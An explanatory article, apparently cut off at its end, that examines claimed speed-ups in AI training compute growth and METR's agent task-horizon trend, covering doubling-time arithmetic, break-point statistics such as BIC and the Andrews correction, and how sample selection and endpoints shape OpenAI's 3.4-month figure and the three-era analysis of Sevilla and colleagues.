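# Claimed breaks in the growth of AI training compute and agent task horizons

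## How growth and trend breaks are measured

Researchers track the growth of artificial intelligence through a few quantities that rise exponentially, and they have several times reported a change in how fast one of them grows. OpenAI found in a 2018 analysis, later extended, that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, compared with roughly every two years before that. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on more systems and divided the history into three eras: slow growth before 2010, fast growth after it, and a separate trend for very large models from late 2015. Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla co-founded, now keeps a database of over 2,700 models trained since 1950.

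METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself over many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but results for models released since 2024 suggest a doubling time closer to three or four months.

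### Compute, logarithmic plots and doubling times

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI's analysis uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations a second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, which OpenAI converts to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

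Epoch AI lists the training compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times that of AlexNet. On a linear plot tall enough to show Grok 4, GPT-4 from 2023 would sit at about one twenty-fourth of the full height, and AlexNet would be indistinguishable from zero. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of compute, so that equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same factor every year, then forms a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

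The doubling time expresses the same rate in months. To convert it into a yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5× | 8× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 380× |
| 5.6 months | 4.4× | 1,700× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 100,000× |
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 200,000× |

Small differences in doubling time matter at the fast end of the table. The last two rows differ by only 0.2 months, but that amounts to a factor of two after five years. Conversely, the doubling time in months is 12 / log2(yearly factor). Epoch AI's headline rate for notable models since 2010 is 4.4× a year, while the regression on the same page gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 5.2×. The regression's rate corresponds to a doubling time of 5.4 months, with an interval from 5.0 to 5.7.

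The size of a speed-up is the ratio of the new slope to the old, which equals the old doubling time divided by the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this ratio to describe a change in doubling time from seven months to four as a speed-up of 7/4, or 1.75×.

### Three shapes of change

A trend break is a date at which a series changes its growth rate or its level. In a slope change, growth is faster or slower from that date on. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which growth may continue at its old rate. Growth can also speed up gradually, without a break. The invented figures below show one quantity over eight years in each case.

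| Year | Slope change | Level shift | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 64 | 512 | 49 |
| 6 | 256 | 1,024 | 181 |
| 7 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 790 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

All three columns agree in years 0, 4 and 8, so an analyst with only those points could not tell them apart. In the slope-change column, the quantity doubles every twelve months until year 4 and every six months afterwards, so a log plot shows two straight lines that meet at a corner. In the level-shift column, it doubles every twelve months throughout, apart from an extra sixteenfold jump after year 4, and the log plot shows two parallel lines with a step between them. In the smooth-acceleration column, the doubling time shrinks from 24 months at the start to under five at the end, and the log plot bends upward without a corner.

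The shapes lead to different forecasts. After year 8, the slope-change series keeps doubling every six months, and the level-shift series doubles every twelve months. The smoothly accelerating series keeps speeding up.

### Fitting two lines

The usual tool is a piecewise linear fit with one joint:

log y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − t0)

Here t is time and t0 is the date of the break. Before t0 the last term is zero and the slope is b. After t0 the slope is b + c, so a positive c means faster growth. With base-2 logarithms and time in years, b is the number of doublings per year before the break, and the doubling time changes at t0 from 12/b months to 12/(b + c) months. To find t0, the analyst tries many dates, fits the other three parameters at each by least squares, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

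The two lines have to meet at t0, so the formula can represent a change in slope but not a jump. Fitted to yearly values of the level-shift series, with the joint at year 4, it gives a doubling time of 8.7 months before the joint and 6.1 months after, although the true doubling time is 12 months on both sides. The jump therefore appears as a speed-up. Adding a term that is zero before t0 and constant after it allows for a jump at t0. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, fitted both versions to British counts of new COVID-19 infections and concluded from the joined version that some of the jumps in the other might not exist.

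Smooth acceleration is harder to rule out. Fitting the same formula to the smooth series, with the joint at year 4, gives doubling times of 12.4 months before the joint and 5.9 months after, almost the same as for a true slope change. The fit is off by no more than 28% in any year. OpenAI aimed for training compute estimates correct to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size would hide the difference between a sudden change in slope and a gradual one.

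According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fit the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. This counts against hyperbolic growth over those years, but it doesn't settle whether the exponential growth rate changed abruptly in 2024.

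Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since setting c to zero recovers the single line. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, puts a price on the extra freedom. For a least-squares fit with n data points, k estimated numbers and a sum of squared errors SSE, it is, up to a constant:

BIC = n · ln(SSE / n) + k · ln(n)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) can be used to test whether a trend is better described by one straight line or by two lines that meet at a break. A lower score is better, and each fitted parameter adds a penalty of ln(n), where n is the number of data points. A break adds two parameters, the change in slope (c) and the date of the break (t0), so its penalty is 2 ln(n). With twelve data points, the two-line fit scores better than a single line only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than about 34%, while with a hundred points a reduction of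 about 9% is enough.

*Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) tested this comparison on 10,000 simulated temperature records, each 70 years long, with and without a change of trend in year 35. In both cases, the differences in BIC were centred on the side favouring the correct model. A dozen AI models spread over six years provide much less data. BIC also ranks only the candidates it is given, so if those are one line and two lines, it will often favour two lines when the data follow a smooth curve. The right penalty for a break date is also in dispute. Nakajima and Ninomiya, working with a related criterion, AIC, derived a penalty of 6 for a date at which the lines jump and 2 for one at which they join, whereas the usual forms of BIC apply the same penalty to both.

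### Why a searched-for date looks too good

The Chow test checks whether growth differed before and after a date chosen in advance, such as the month a new kind of chip went on sale. It fits separate lines to the two periods, compares their errors with those of a single line fitted to all the data, and expresses the improvement as an F-statistic. At the 5% significance level, it wrongly indicates a break in one of every twenty cases where there is none.

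People found most claimed breaks in AI trends by looking at the plot, or having a computer try every date, and picking the date where growth before and after differed most. If twenty candidate dates were each tested at the 5% significance level and the tests were independent, a series with no break would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

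Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, derived the correct large-sample thresholds for testing for a break at an unknown date. The standard thresholds fail because the break date has no meaning if there is no break, which violates an assumption behind them. Even the corrected thresholds can be unreliable in small samples. Hansen (2012), in the forecasting lectures *Structural Breaks*, searched about fifty years of quarterly American GDP data for a break and found a largest test statistic of 27. Andrews's thresholds give this a p-value of 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. When Hansen instead simulated data without a break and ran the same search on them, the p-value rose to 0.106. The break date was also uncertain, since one method gave a 90% interval of three years and another gave one of thirty.

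*TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, applied the correction for searching over break dates. It tested every model's release date that left at least three models on each side as a possible break. For its performance multiplier, one of two measures it tracked, the largest F-statistic was 7.2. That would be significant at the 5% level for a single date chosen beforehand, where the threshold is about 4.1 with ten residual degrees of freedom. After correcting for the search, the p-value was 0.12, and the study kept a single trend line.

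Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of observations from the search for a break, because a line through two or three points can take almost any slope. These tests have little power to detect breaks near the end of a series. This is a problem for the claimed 2024 break in task horizons, which was close to the end of the data available in early 2025.

### Choices that can create or erase a break

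Before fitting a trend, an analyst has to decide which models to include. OpenAI plotted well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. Epoch AI's regression includes 428 notable models of every size. Both rules are valid, but one tracks record-setters and the other tracks all notable models. If a sample shifts from one group towards the other over time, the measured growth rate will change even if the rate within each group is constant. In Sevilla and colleagues' data for 2016 to 2022, training compute doubles every 6.7 months when all models are grouped together, but when they are split by size, it doubles every 5.9 months for ordinary models and every 10.7 months for very large ones. METR does not measure every release, so a gap in its series may reflect a shortage of staff time.

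The start and end dates of the window matter as much. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubled every 3.7 months from September 2012 to December 2017, and every 4.5 months from then until February 2022. A single trend line through the whole period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the trend line for the early years ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the one for the later years starts much lower, at about 5 × 10^19. OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months is therefore close to the result for the window ending in 2017, but looks far too fast compared with the result for the full period.

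The estimated doubling time for agent task horizons is shorter when only recent models are included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times under its original task suite of 196 days for all years, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Under a revised suite, the figures are 197, 131 and 89 days. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could a few strong models at the end of a short window. METR gives no confidence interval for the windows that start in 2024.

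When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, researchers must either drop the model, which changes the sample, or estimate its compute, which requires assumptions. Estimates can differ widely even for a famous system. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of its 2018 chart, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The figures in Epoch AI's table imply a ratio of about 1,400.

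When METR revised its task suite, it did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their time-horizon estimates from the original suite. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 that it did rerun fell by 35% and 57%. If rerunning the older models would also have lowered their estimates, the early part of the combined trend line starts too high and rises too gently, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

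An error that makes every value too high by the same factor moves the whole line up on a log plot but leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its revised suite and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, varied the treatment of human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Errors that grow or shrink along the series can change the doubling time more. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data. If so, the measured times for those tasks are too short by a margin that grows with difficulty, and the doubling time could change.

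## OpenAI's 2018 record of the largest training runs

The claim that training compute doubles every few months goes back to *AI and compute*, a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published in May 2018. Its chart plots fifteen results, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in late 2017. The chart shows the compute used to train each model, which OpenAI considered more likely than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre to track how powerful the best models are.

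### How OpenAI chose and measured the results

OpenAI set no threshold for how well known, compute-heavy or well documented a result had to be, so another analyst could not rebuild the list from these three rules alone. One of the fifteen results, DQN, a December 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, fits the rules poorly because it used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier.

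OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. For most papers it counted the arithmetic directly:

compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × epochs

A forward pass is one run of the network on one example, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, 11.4 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, 1.2 million images and 128 epochs give a total of about 10^19 FLOP, or 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

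When a paper lacked the detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33% for graphics processors (GPUs). The post includes the calculations for eleven of the fifteen results. The dates below are when the papers or results first appeared.

| Result | Date | Petaflop/s-days, from counting operations | Petaflop/s-days, from chips and time |
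|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | July 2012 | | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | November 2013 | | 0.0062 |
| DQN | December 2013 | 0.000027 | |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 0.117 | |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | | 79 |
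| Xception | October 2016 | | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | 31 |

Where both methods apply, they differ by about 40% at most, well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI aimed for. OpenAI's judgement calls affect the estimates more. Google's production translation system had far more training data than the version described in its paper, so OpenAI multiplied that entry by about 32, the midpoint between 10 and 100 on a log scale. Neural Architecture Search, a method for designing networks automatically, trained 12,800 small networks, each using less compute than AlexNet, and OpenAI counted them as one run.

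OpenAI also divided the chart into four periods by eye:

- Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning.
- From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, for 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
- From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 faster GPUs, for 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Adding more chips brought diminishing returns.
- In 2016 and 2017, architecture search, very large batches of training data, expert iteration (the self-improvement method behind AlphaGo Zero) and Google's specialised TPU chips let developers spread training over many more processors.

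These periods differ in how people trained models, but a single straight line covers everything from 2012 to 2017, so they don't mark changes in the growth rate. The original chart had no results from before 2012, so it could not show that growth sped up that year. OpenAI's baseline was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

### The correction and the older results

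OpenAI later corrected three figures in its opening sentence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes the original version. In it, OpenAI wrote that compute had doubled every 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law, and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, compared with 12-fold under Moore's law. The corrected version gives a doubling time of 3.4 months for compute and two years for Moore's law, which reduces the growth under Moore's law to 7-fold.

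The caption that AI Impacts copied already gave the best fit as 3.43 months, so 3.4 is the better rounding. The new figure for Moore's law changes the size of the supposed break more. Under the old wording, training compute was growing about five times as fast as Moore's law (18 / 3.5), and under the new one about seven times as fast (24 / 3.4).

In 2019, OpenAI added about ten older results in an addendum that Sevilla and colleagues credit to Girish Sastry and others. The earliest was the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. The compute used for training doubled roughly every two years until 2012, so OpenAI now described a first era of growth that roughly tracked Moore's law and a modern era of much faster growth. The booms and busts in AI funding are hardly visible in the older data, but the data cover only systems that learn. That excludes expert systems, programs built from hand-written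 rules, which had attracted much of the investment.

OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for the older results, which is accurate enough for a series this long. Fifty-three years at one doubling every two years is 26.5 doublings, and a tenfold error at one end changes the count by 3.3. The doubling time would still lie between 21 and 27 months, far longer than 3.4 months.

The evidence for the date of the break is weaker. OpenAI added older results to a chart that already began in 2012 and did not search for the date at which two trend lines fit the data best. About ten results over half a century are too few to show whether growth changed in 2012 or a few years earlier.

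### Recomputing the 3.4 months

The first and last records are enough to reproduce the headline rate. A 300,000-fold increase is 18.2 doublings, since log2(300,000) = 18.2. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later:

61 months / 18.2 doublings = 3.4 months per doubling

This calculation relies heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's model table implies a much lower ratio of 1,400 between the two programs, which would mean only 10.5 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. But Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* puts AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, in agreement with OpenAI.

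A least-squares line through the eleven results in the table, using operation counts where available, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This fit leaves out the two DeepMind programs. It also leaves out GoogLeNet and a bot for the video game Dota 2, for which OpenAI shows no calculation. Adding AlphaGo Zero shortens the doubling time to about 3.3 months. The fast growth was therefore already visible in late 2016, before DeepMind set its records.

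However, eleven scattered points give only a rough estimate of the doubling time, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 7.3 months. Dropping DQN alone lengthens the doubling time to 4.1 months, and so does removing the 32-fold adjustment to the translation system.

Sevilla and colleagues had 31 systems for the same window and estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2. Without the seven largest-scale systems, their estimate was 4.5 months. All of these estimates imply growth much faster than Moore's law, but the data can't distinguish a doubling time of 3.4 months from one of four or five.

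### Picking large runs and stopping at a record

A rule that favours compute-heavy results makes the trend line steeper if the ratio of their compute to that of typical results grows over time. Suppose the compute of a typical result grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. If the chosen results use ten times as much compute as a typical one in the first year and a thousand times as much five years later, their compute grows tenfold a year. The doubling time then appears to be 3.6 months, even though it is still six months for typical results.

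OpenAI's appendix allows a small check on this, because it lists six important results that used modest amounts of compute and were left out of the main analysis. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its training run used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much four months later. Adding all six to the eleven results, and treating OpenAI's upper limits as exact values, gives a doubling time of 3.8 months. The bias looks mild on this evidence, but five of the six results date from 2013 and 2014, so they are a weak test of whether the gap widened later.

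Ending the data at a record is a separate problem, because the data don't yet include the quiet period that follows. According to Epoch AI, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and language models took two years to reach the same scale. The line through the eleven results is at about 60 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero was some thirty times above it. If growth is calculated from only the first and last points, a last point ten times above the trend adds 3.3 doublings. Without those doublings, OpenAI's doubling time would be 4.1 months instead of 3.4.

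Moving the endpoint shows the effect. Each row below starts from AlexNet.

| Last model | Months since AlexNet | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Machine Translation, September 2016 | 48 | 14,000× | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 61 | 300,000× | 3.4 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 92 | 600,000× | 4.8 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126 | 42,000,000× | 5.0 months |

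### What followed

The earliest critics accepted the trend but asked how long it could last. Two months after OpenAI published its record, Carey compared the growth in compute with the falling price of computing and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, that cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within about 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five to six years. Even a thousandfold drop in hardware prices would extend the trend by only three or four years.

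Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts revised in February 2019, disputed many readers' interpretation of the trend as a sign that very capable AI would come sooner. Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had also produced less progress than they thought. The data also described only the best-funded projects, and so might not reflect the compute available to a typical researcher.

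Growth in the largest runs slowed well before budgets came near Carey's limits. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, cost perhaps $4.6 million to train. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's chart and argued that growth had stalled soon after the 2018 post. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of more than two years.

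Lyzhov's comparison is biased in the opposite direction from OpenAI's because it starts at an exceptionally high point. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting runs because outliers are likely to dominate the results. In their data for 2015 to 2022, the compute used in record-setting runs doubles about once a year if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, and about as fast as in 2010 to 2015 if they are excluded. Part of the stall was therefore the rest of the field catching up with these two DeepMind outliers.

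Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) analysed 57 systems from 1957 to 2021, including all those in OpenAI's analysis, which helped separate the effect of OpenAI's sample from the effect of the period it covered. Between AlexNet and AlphaZero, compute doubled every 3.6 months, almost exactly as OpenAI had found. From 2012 to mid-2021, it doubled every 6.2 months. The 28 systems released after OpenAI's period account for most of the difference, and only three of them (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3) used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. Heim warned that the dataset was incomplete and the selection of systems ambiguous. The 2022 database, with about twice as many systems, gave a similar doubling time of roughly six months.

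Unlike those who thought the old trend had already ended, Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute* that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, and that a slowdown might have just begun. Their own numbers fit this poorly. On their trend line, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. The trend line had passed a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021.

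GPT-4 makes a longer test possible. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within that period and 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. At 3.4 months per doubling, 65 months is 19.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 570,000:

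1.6 × 10^23 FLOP × 570,000 ≈ 9 × 10^28 FLOP

GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and its estimated compute is about 2.1 × 10^25. The extended trend is therefore too high by a factor of about 4,400. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compute doubled about every nine months.

The size of this gap depends mostly on the starting point. Using the unrounded doubling time of 3.43 months only reduces the gap to a factor of about 3,900. Starting from Epoch AI's much lower value for AlphaGo Zero reduces it to a factor of about twenty. The line through the eleven earlier results, which excludes AlphaGo Zero, is still more than fifty times too high by March 2023. An error of a factor of two or three in GPT-4's estimated compute would not close any of these gaps.

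Later data also point to a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018, doubling every 5.8 months. The 80% interval for the date of the change is October 2016 to August 2019.

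## The 2022 database and its three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues objected that OpenAI's 2018 analysis had only about 15 data points and left out newer models such as GPT-3. They collected 123 systems from 1952 to early 2022, then the largest dataset of its kind. In their data, training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also described a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, whose training compute doubled only about every ten months. The speed-up around 2010 still appears with other choices of data and method, but the separate group of large models depends heavily on how one sorts the systems.

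### What counted as a milestone

To enter the database, a system had to have a learning component and advance the state of the art, and its developers had to report experimental results. It also had to be notable for at least one reason, such as a paper with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major improvement on earlier results or use in an important product. If several papers described the same system, Sevilla and colleagues kept the most influential one.

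They used their own judgement to select systems from 2020 onwards, because citations take years to build up. This change falls in the middle of their third era, and they expected subjective selection to favour large, recent models. The database also over-represents systems with published papers in English and under-represents closed commercial systems.

A larger sample would contain more little-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. Such papers are easier to find for recent years than for the 1970s. Sevilla and colleagues reasoned that adding them would make growth before 2010 look slightly slower and recent growth slightly faster. If so, growth sped up around 2010 by more than the database shows.

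### Estimating compute and removing outliers

The team used the same two methods as OpenAI. They counted only the final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it. If a paper did not name the chip, they often guessed it from the year of publication.

They also often assumed that GPUs ran at 10% of their peak speed. In a separate guide to these methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, which would make the same estimate three or four times higher. Even if such an error affected only one end of the series, it would change the doubling time little. Their line from AlexNet to February 2022 contains about 20 doublings, and a fourfold error at one end would add or remove two, making the doubling time 5.2 or 6.3 months instead of 5.7.

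To calculate confidence intervals, they randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and fitted a line to each sample. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between one half and two. This allows for separate errors in each estimate, but not for a wrong assumption about utilisation that many estimates share.

To find outliers, they compared each system with others from about the same time:

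Z = (log C − average log C of nearby systems) / standard deviation of log C among nearby systems

Here C is training compute. "Nearby" means within 1.5 years in the paper's methods description and within two years in its table of definitions. The team removed the five systems with a Z-score below −2, which used exceptionally little compute for their time, leaving 118. Many of the five were from new areas such as poker, hide-and-seek and the card game Hanabi. The team kept exceptionally large models because they wanted to study the frontier.

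### The doubling times

The table gives one fit for each era. The first row includes only models that used more compute than any model before them. The second row converts a growth rate of 4.4× a year, with an interval from 3.8× to 5.3×, into months.

| Era | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2009 (record-setting models) | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4–30.4 |
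| Deep learning, 2010–2022 (all models) | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 |
| Large scale, 2016–2022 (large models only) | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6–21.9 |

Only about 20 of the 118 systems date from before 2010, so the older rate is uncertain. Even so, the low end of its interval is more than twice the high end of the interval for the deep-learning era, and no plausible error in individual estimates would eliminate that difference.

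Training compute also grew quickly after 2010 in several kinds of AI. It doubled every 6.0 months for 25 vision systems, every 4.8 months for 36 language systems and every 6.8 months for 19 systems in other areas. The estimate for the 13 game-playing systems was 4.5 months, but with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 35.5. The lower end is negative because the line fitted to the game systems sloped downwards in some of the random resamples, so these systems give almost no information about the trend.

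Sevilla and colleagues also write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. But a six-month doubling time gives a factor of only about 17 million over twelve years. Reaching 10 billion would take 33 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The figure seems to come from comparing an ordinary system from around 2010, at roughly 10^14 FLOP, with the largest of 2022, at about 10^24, so it includes the difference between ordinary and very large models as well as growth over time.

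### Separating the large-scale models

The team reused the Z-score to pick out large-scale models. From 2016 on, any model with a Z-score above 0.76 counted as large-scale and the rest as regular-scale. They first marked the large models on the plot by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. The large-scale group had only 20 models, and the team listed 13 that could reasonably go in either group, including the image generator DALL-E and Microsoft's language model Turing NLG.

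As a check, they repeated the fits with two lower thresholds. The expected column below shows how many of the 83 systems would pass each threshold if log compute followed a single bell curve, with no separate group.

| Threshold | Large models found | Number expected from one bell curve | Doubling time, large models | Doubling time, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 19 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.5) |
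| 0.60 | 26 | 23 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 6.0 months (4.6–8.6) |
| 0.54 | 32 | 24 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 6.7 months (4.9–9.9) |

The doubling times barely change, and Sevilla and colleagues took this as a sign that their result is fairly robust. But all three thresholds divide the same data in nearly the same place, so comparing them can't show whether two groups exist. If large models formed a distinct group, few models would lie near the boundary. But 12 models have Z-scores between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as we would expect if the scores followed a single bell curve.

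Sorting also creates a gap between the groups even when the data have none. The single line through all 93 systems since AlexNet has an R² of 0.60, so it accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. Systems therefore typically lie a factor of about 20 above or below the line. Cutting a bell curve of that width at 0.76 standard deviations gives an upper part whose average is about 170 times that of the lower part.

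A moving threshold does not explain why the large models grew more slowly, because models above and below it would grow equally fast if the spread of compute stayed constant. The slower growth means that the gap in compute between the largest models and the rest narrowed. The evidence for this is moderate, since the intervals for the two groups' doubling times overlap between 7.6 and 8.5 months.

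Record-setting models offer a test that does not rely on Z-scores. Their compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 (seven models) and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022 (nine models, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero). The growth rate was almost the same, but the earlier line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^21, over 300 times higher. This level shift supports the view that something unusual happened in late 2015. The size of the jump is uncertain because the lines are fitted to so few models and are not required to meet. The fits also show a 200-fold jump in 2009, where the paper describes only a change in slope.

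With the AlphaGo programs included, the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 is 8.5 months in the paper's table but one year in its text. The interval, from 2.3 to 19.3 months, includes both figures.

### How far ahead the large models were

Sevilla and colleagues give two ranges for the compute gap between large and regular models, and the ranges overlap only at 100 times. The gap is 10 to 100 times in the paper's abstract and two to three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000 times, in their summary post.

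The fitted lines largely reconcile them, because the gap shrank:

| | Regular-scale line | Large-scale line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2016 | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1,000 |
| February 2022 | 1 × 10^22 FLOP | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 60 |

The ratio fell below 100 around the start of 2021, so the summary post describes most of the period and the abstract describes the end of it. The lines are always more than a factor of ten apart, but a factor of ten is close to the threshold, because with a typical spread of a factor of 20, a Z-score of 0.76 corresponds to about ten times the average compute of nearby systems.

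Sorting alone would produce a ratio of 170, but the ratio was 1,000 in 2016 and 60 in 2022. This fits a burst of unusually large training runs that the rest of the field later began to catch up with. If both trends had kept their growth rates, they would have met around 2029, so the large-scale trend could not have stayed separate for long while growing more slowly.

Sevilla and colleagues attributed the burst to a sharp increase in what companies were willing to spend on flagship projects. They quote outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These three rough estimates show falling costs, so they are weak evidence for a lasting move to larger budgets. The team acknowledged that, without inside knowledge, they found it hard to tell whether such projects were a different category or a continuation of the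 trend.

They offered four possible reasons for the slower growth among large models:

- The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 raised prices. Some GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price.
- Developers had to learn how to split one training run across many machines.
- Budgets could not keep growing at the same rate. Google's T5 language project may already have cost $10 million.
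- Companies may have kept some of their largest models secret.

The chip shortage began four years into the period, so it can explain only the later part of the slowdown. If some models were kept secret, part of the slowdown would not be real. The paper does not test these explanations against each other.

### Starting the deep-learning era in 2010 or 2012

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to date the deep-learning era from 2010, rather than from AlexNet in September 2012 as many histories do, because earlier systems already had the features that made AlexNet famous. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, and by 2009 one group had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. By 2012 another team had built networks with nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Networks from 2010 and 2011 had also made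 large, clear gains over earlier methods at reading handwritten digits.

Speech recognition also changed before AlexNet. At a 2009 workshop, researchers argued that progress in the field would require deep networks, and by early 2012 the leading speech labs agreed.

The choice of starting year makes almost no difference to the later growth rate. Compute doubles every 5.6 months if the era starts in 2010, and every 5.7 months if it starts with AlexNet. This similarity is to be expected, because the first fit has 98 systems and the second has 93, so only about five systems move from one era to the other.

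The comparison also does not show when growth sped up. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 based on the history of the technology and did not test which break date let two lines fit the compute data best. With about 20 systems before 2010 and five in the disputed years, the data are consistent with a break in either year or a gradual change over several years.

### One trend after 2010

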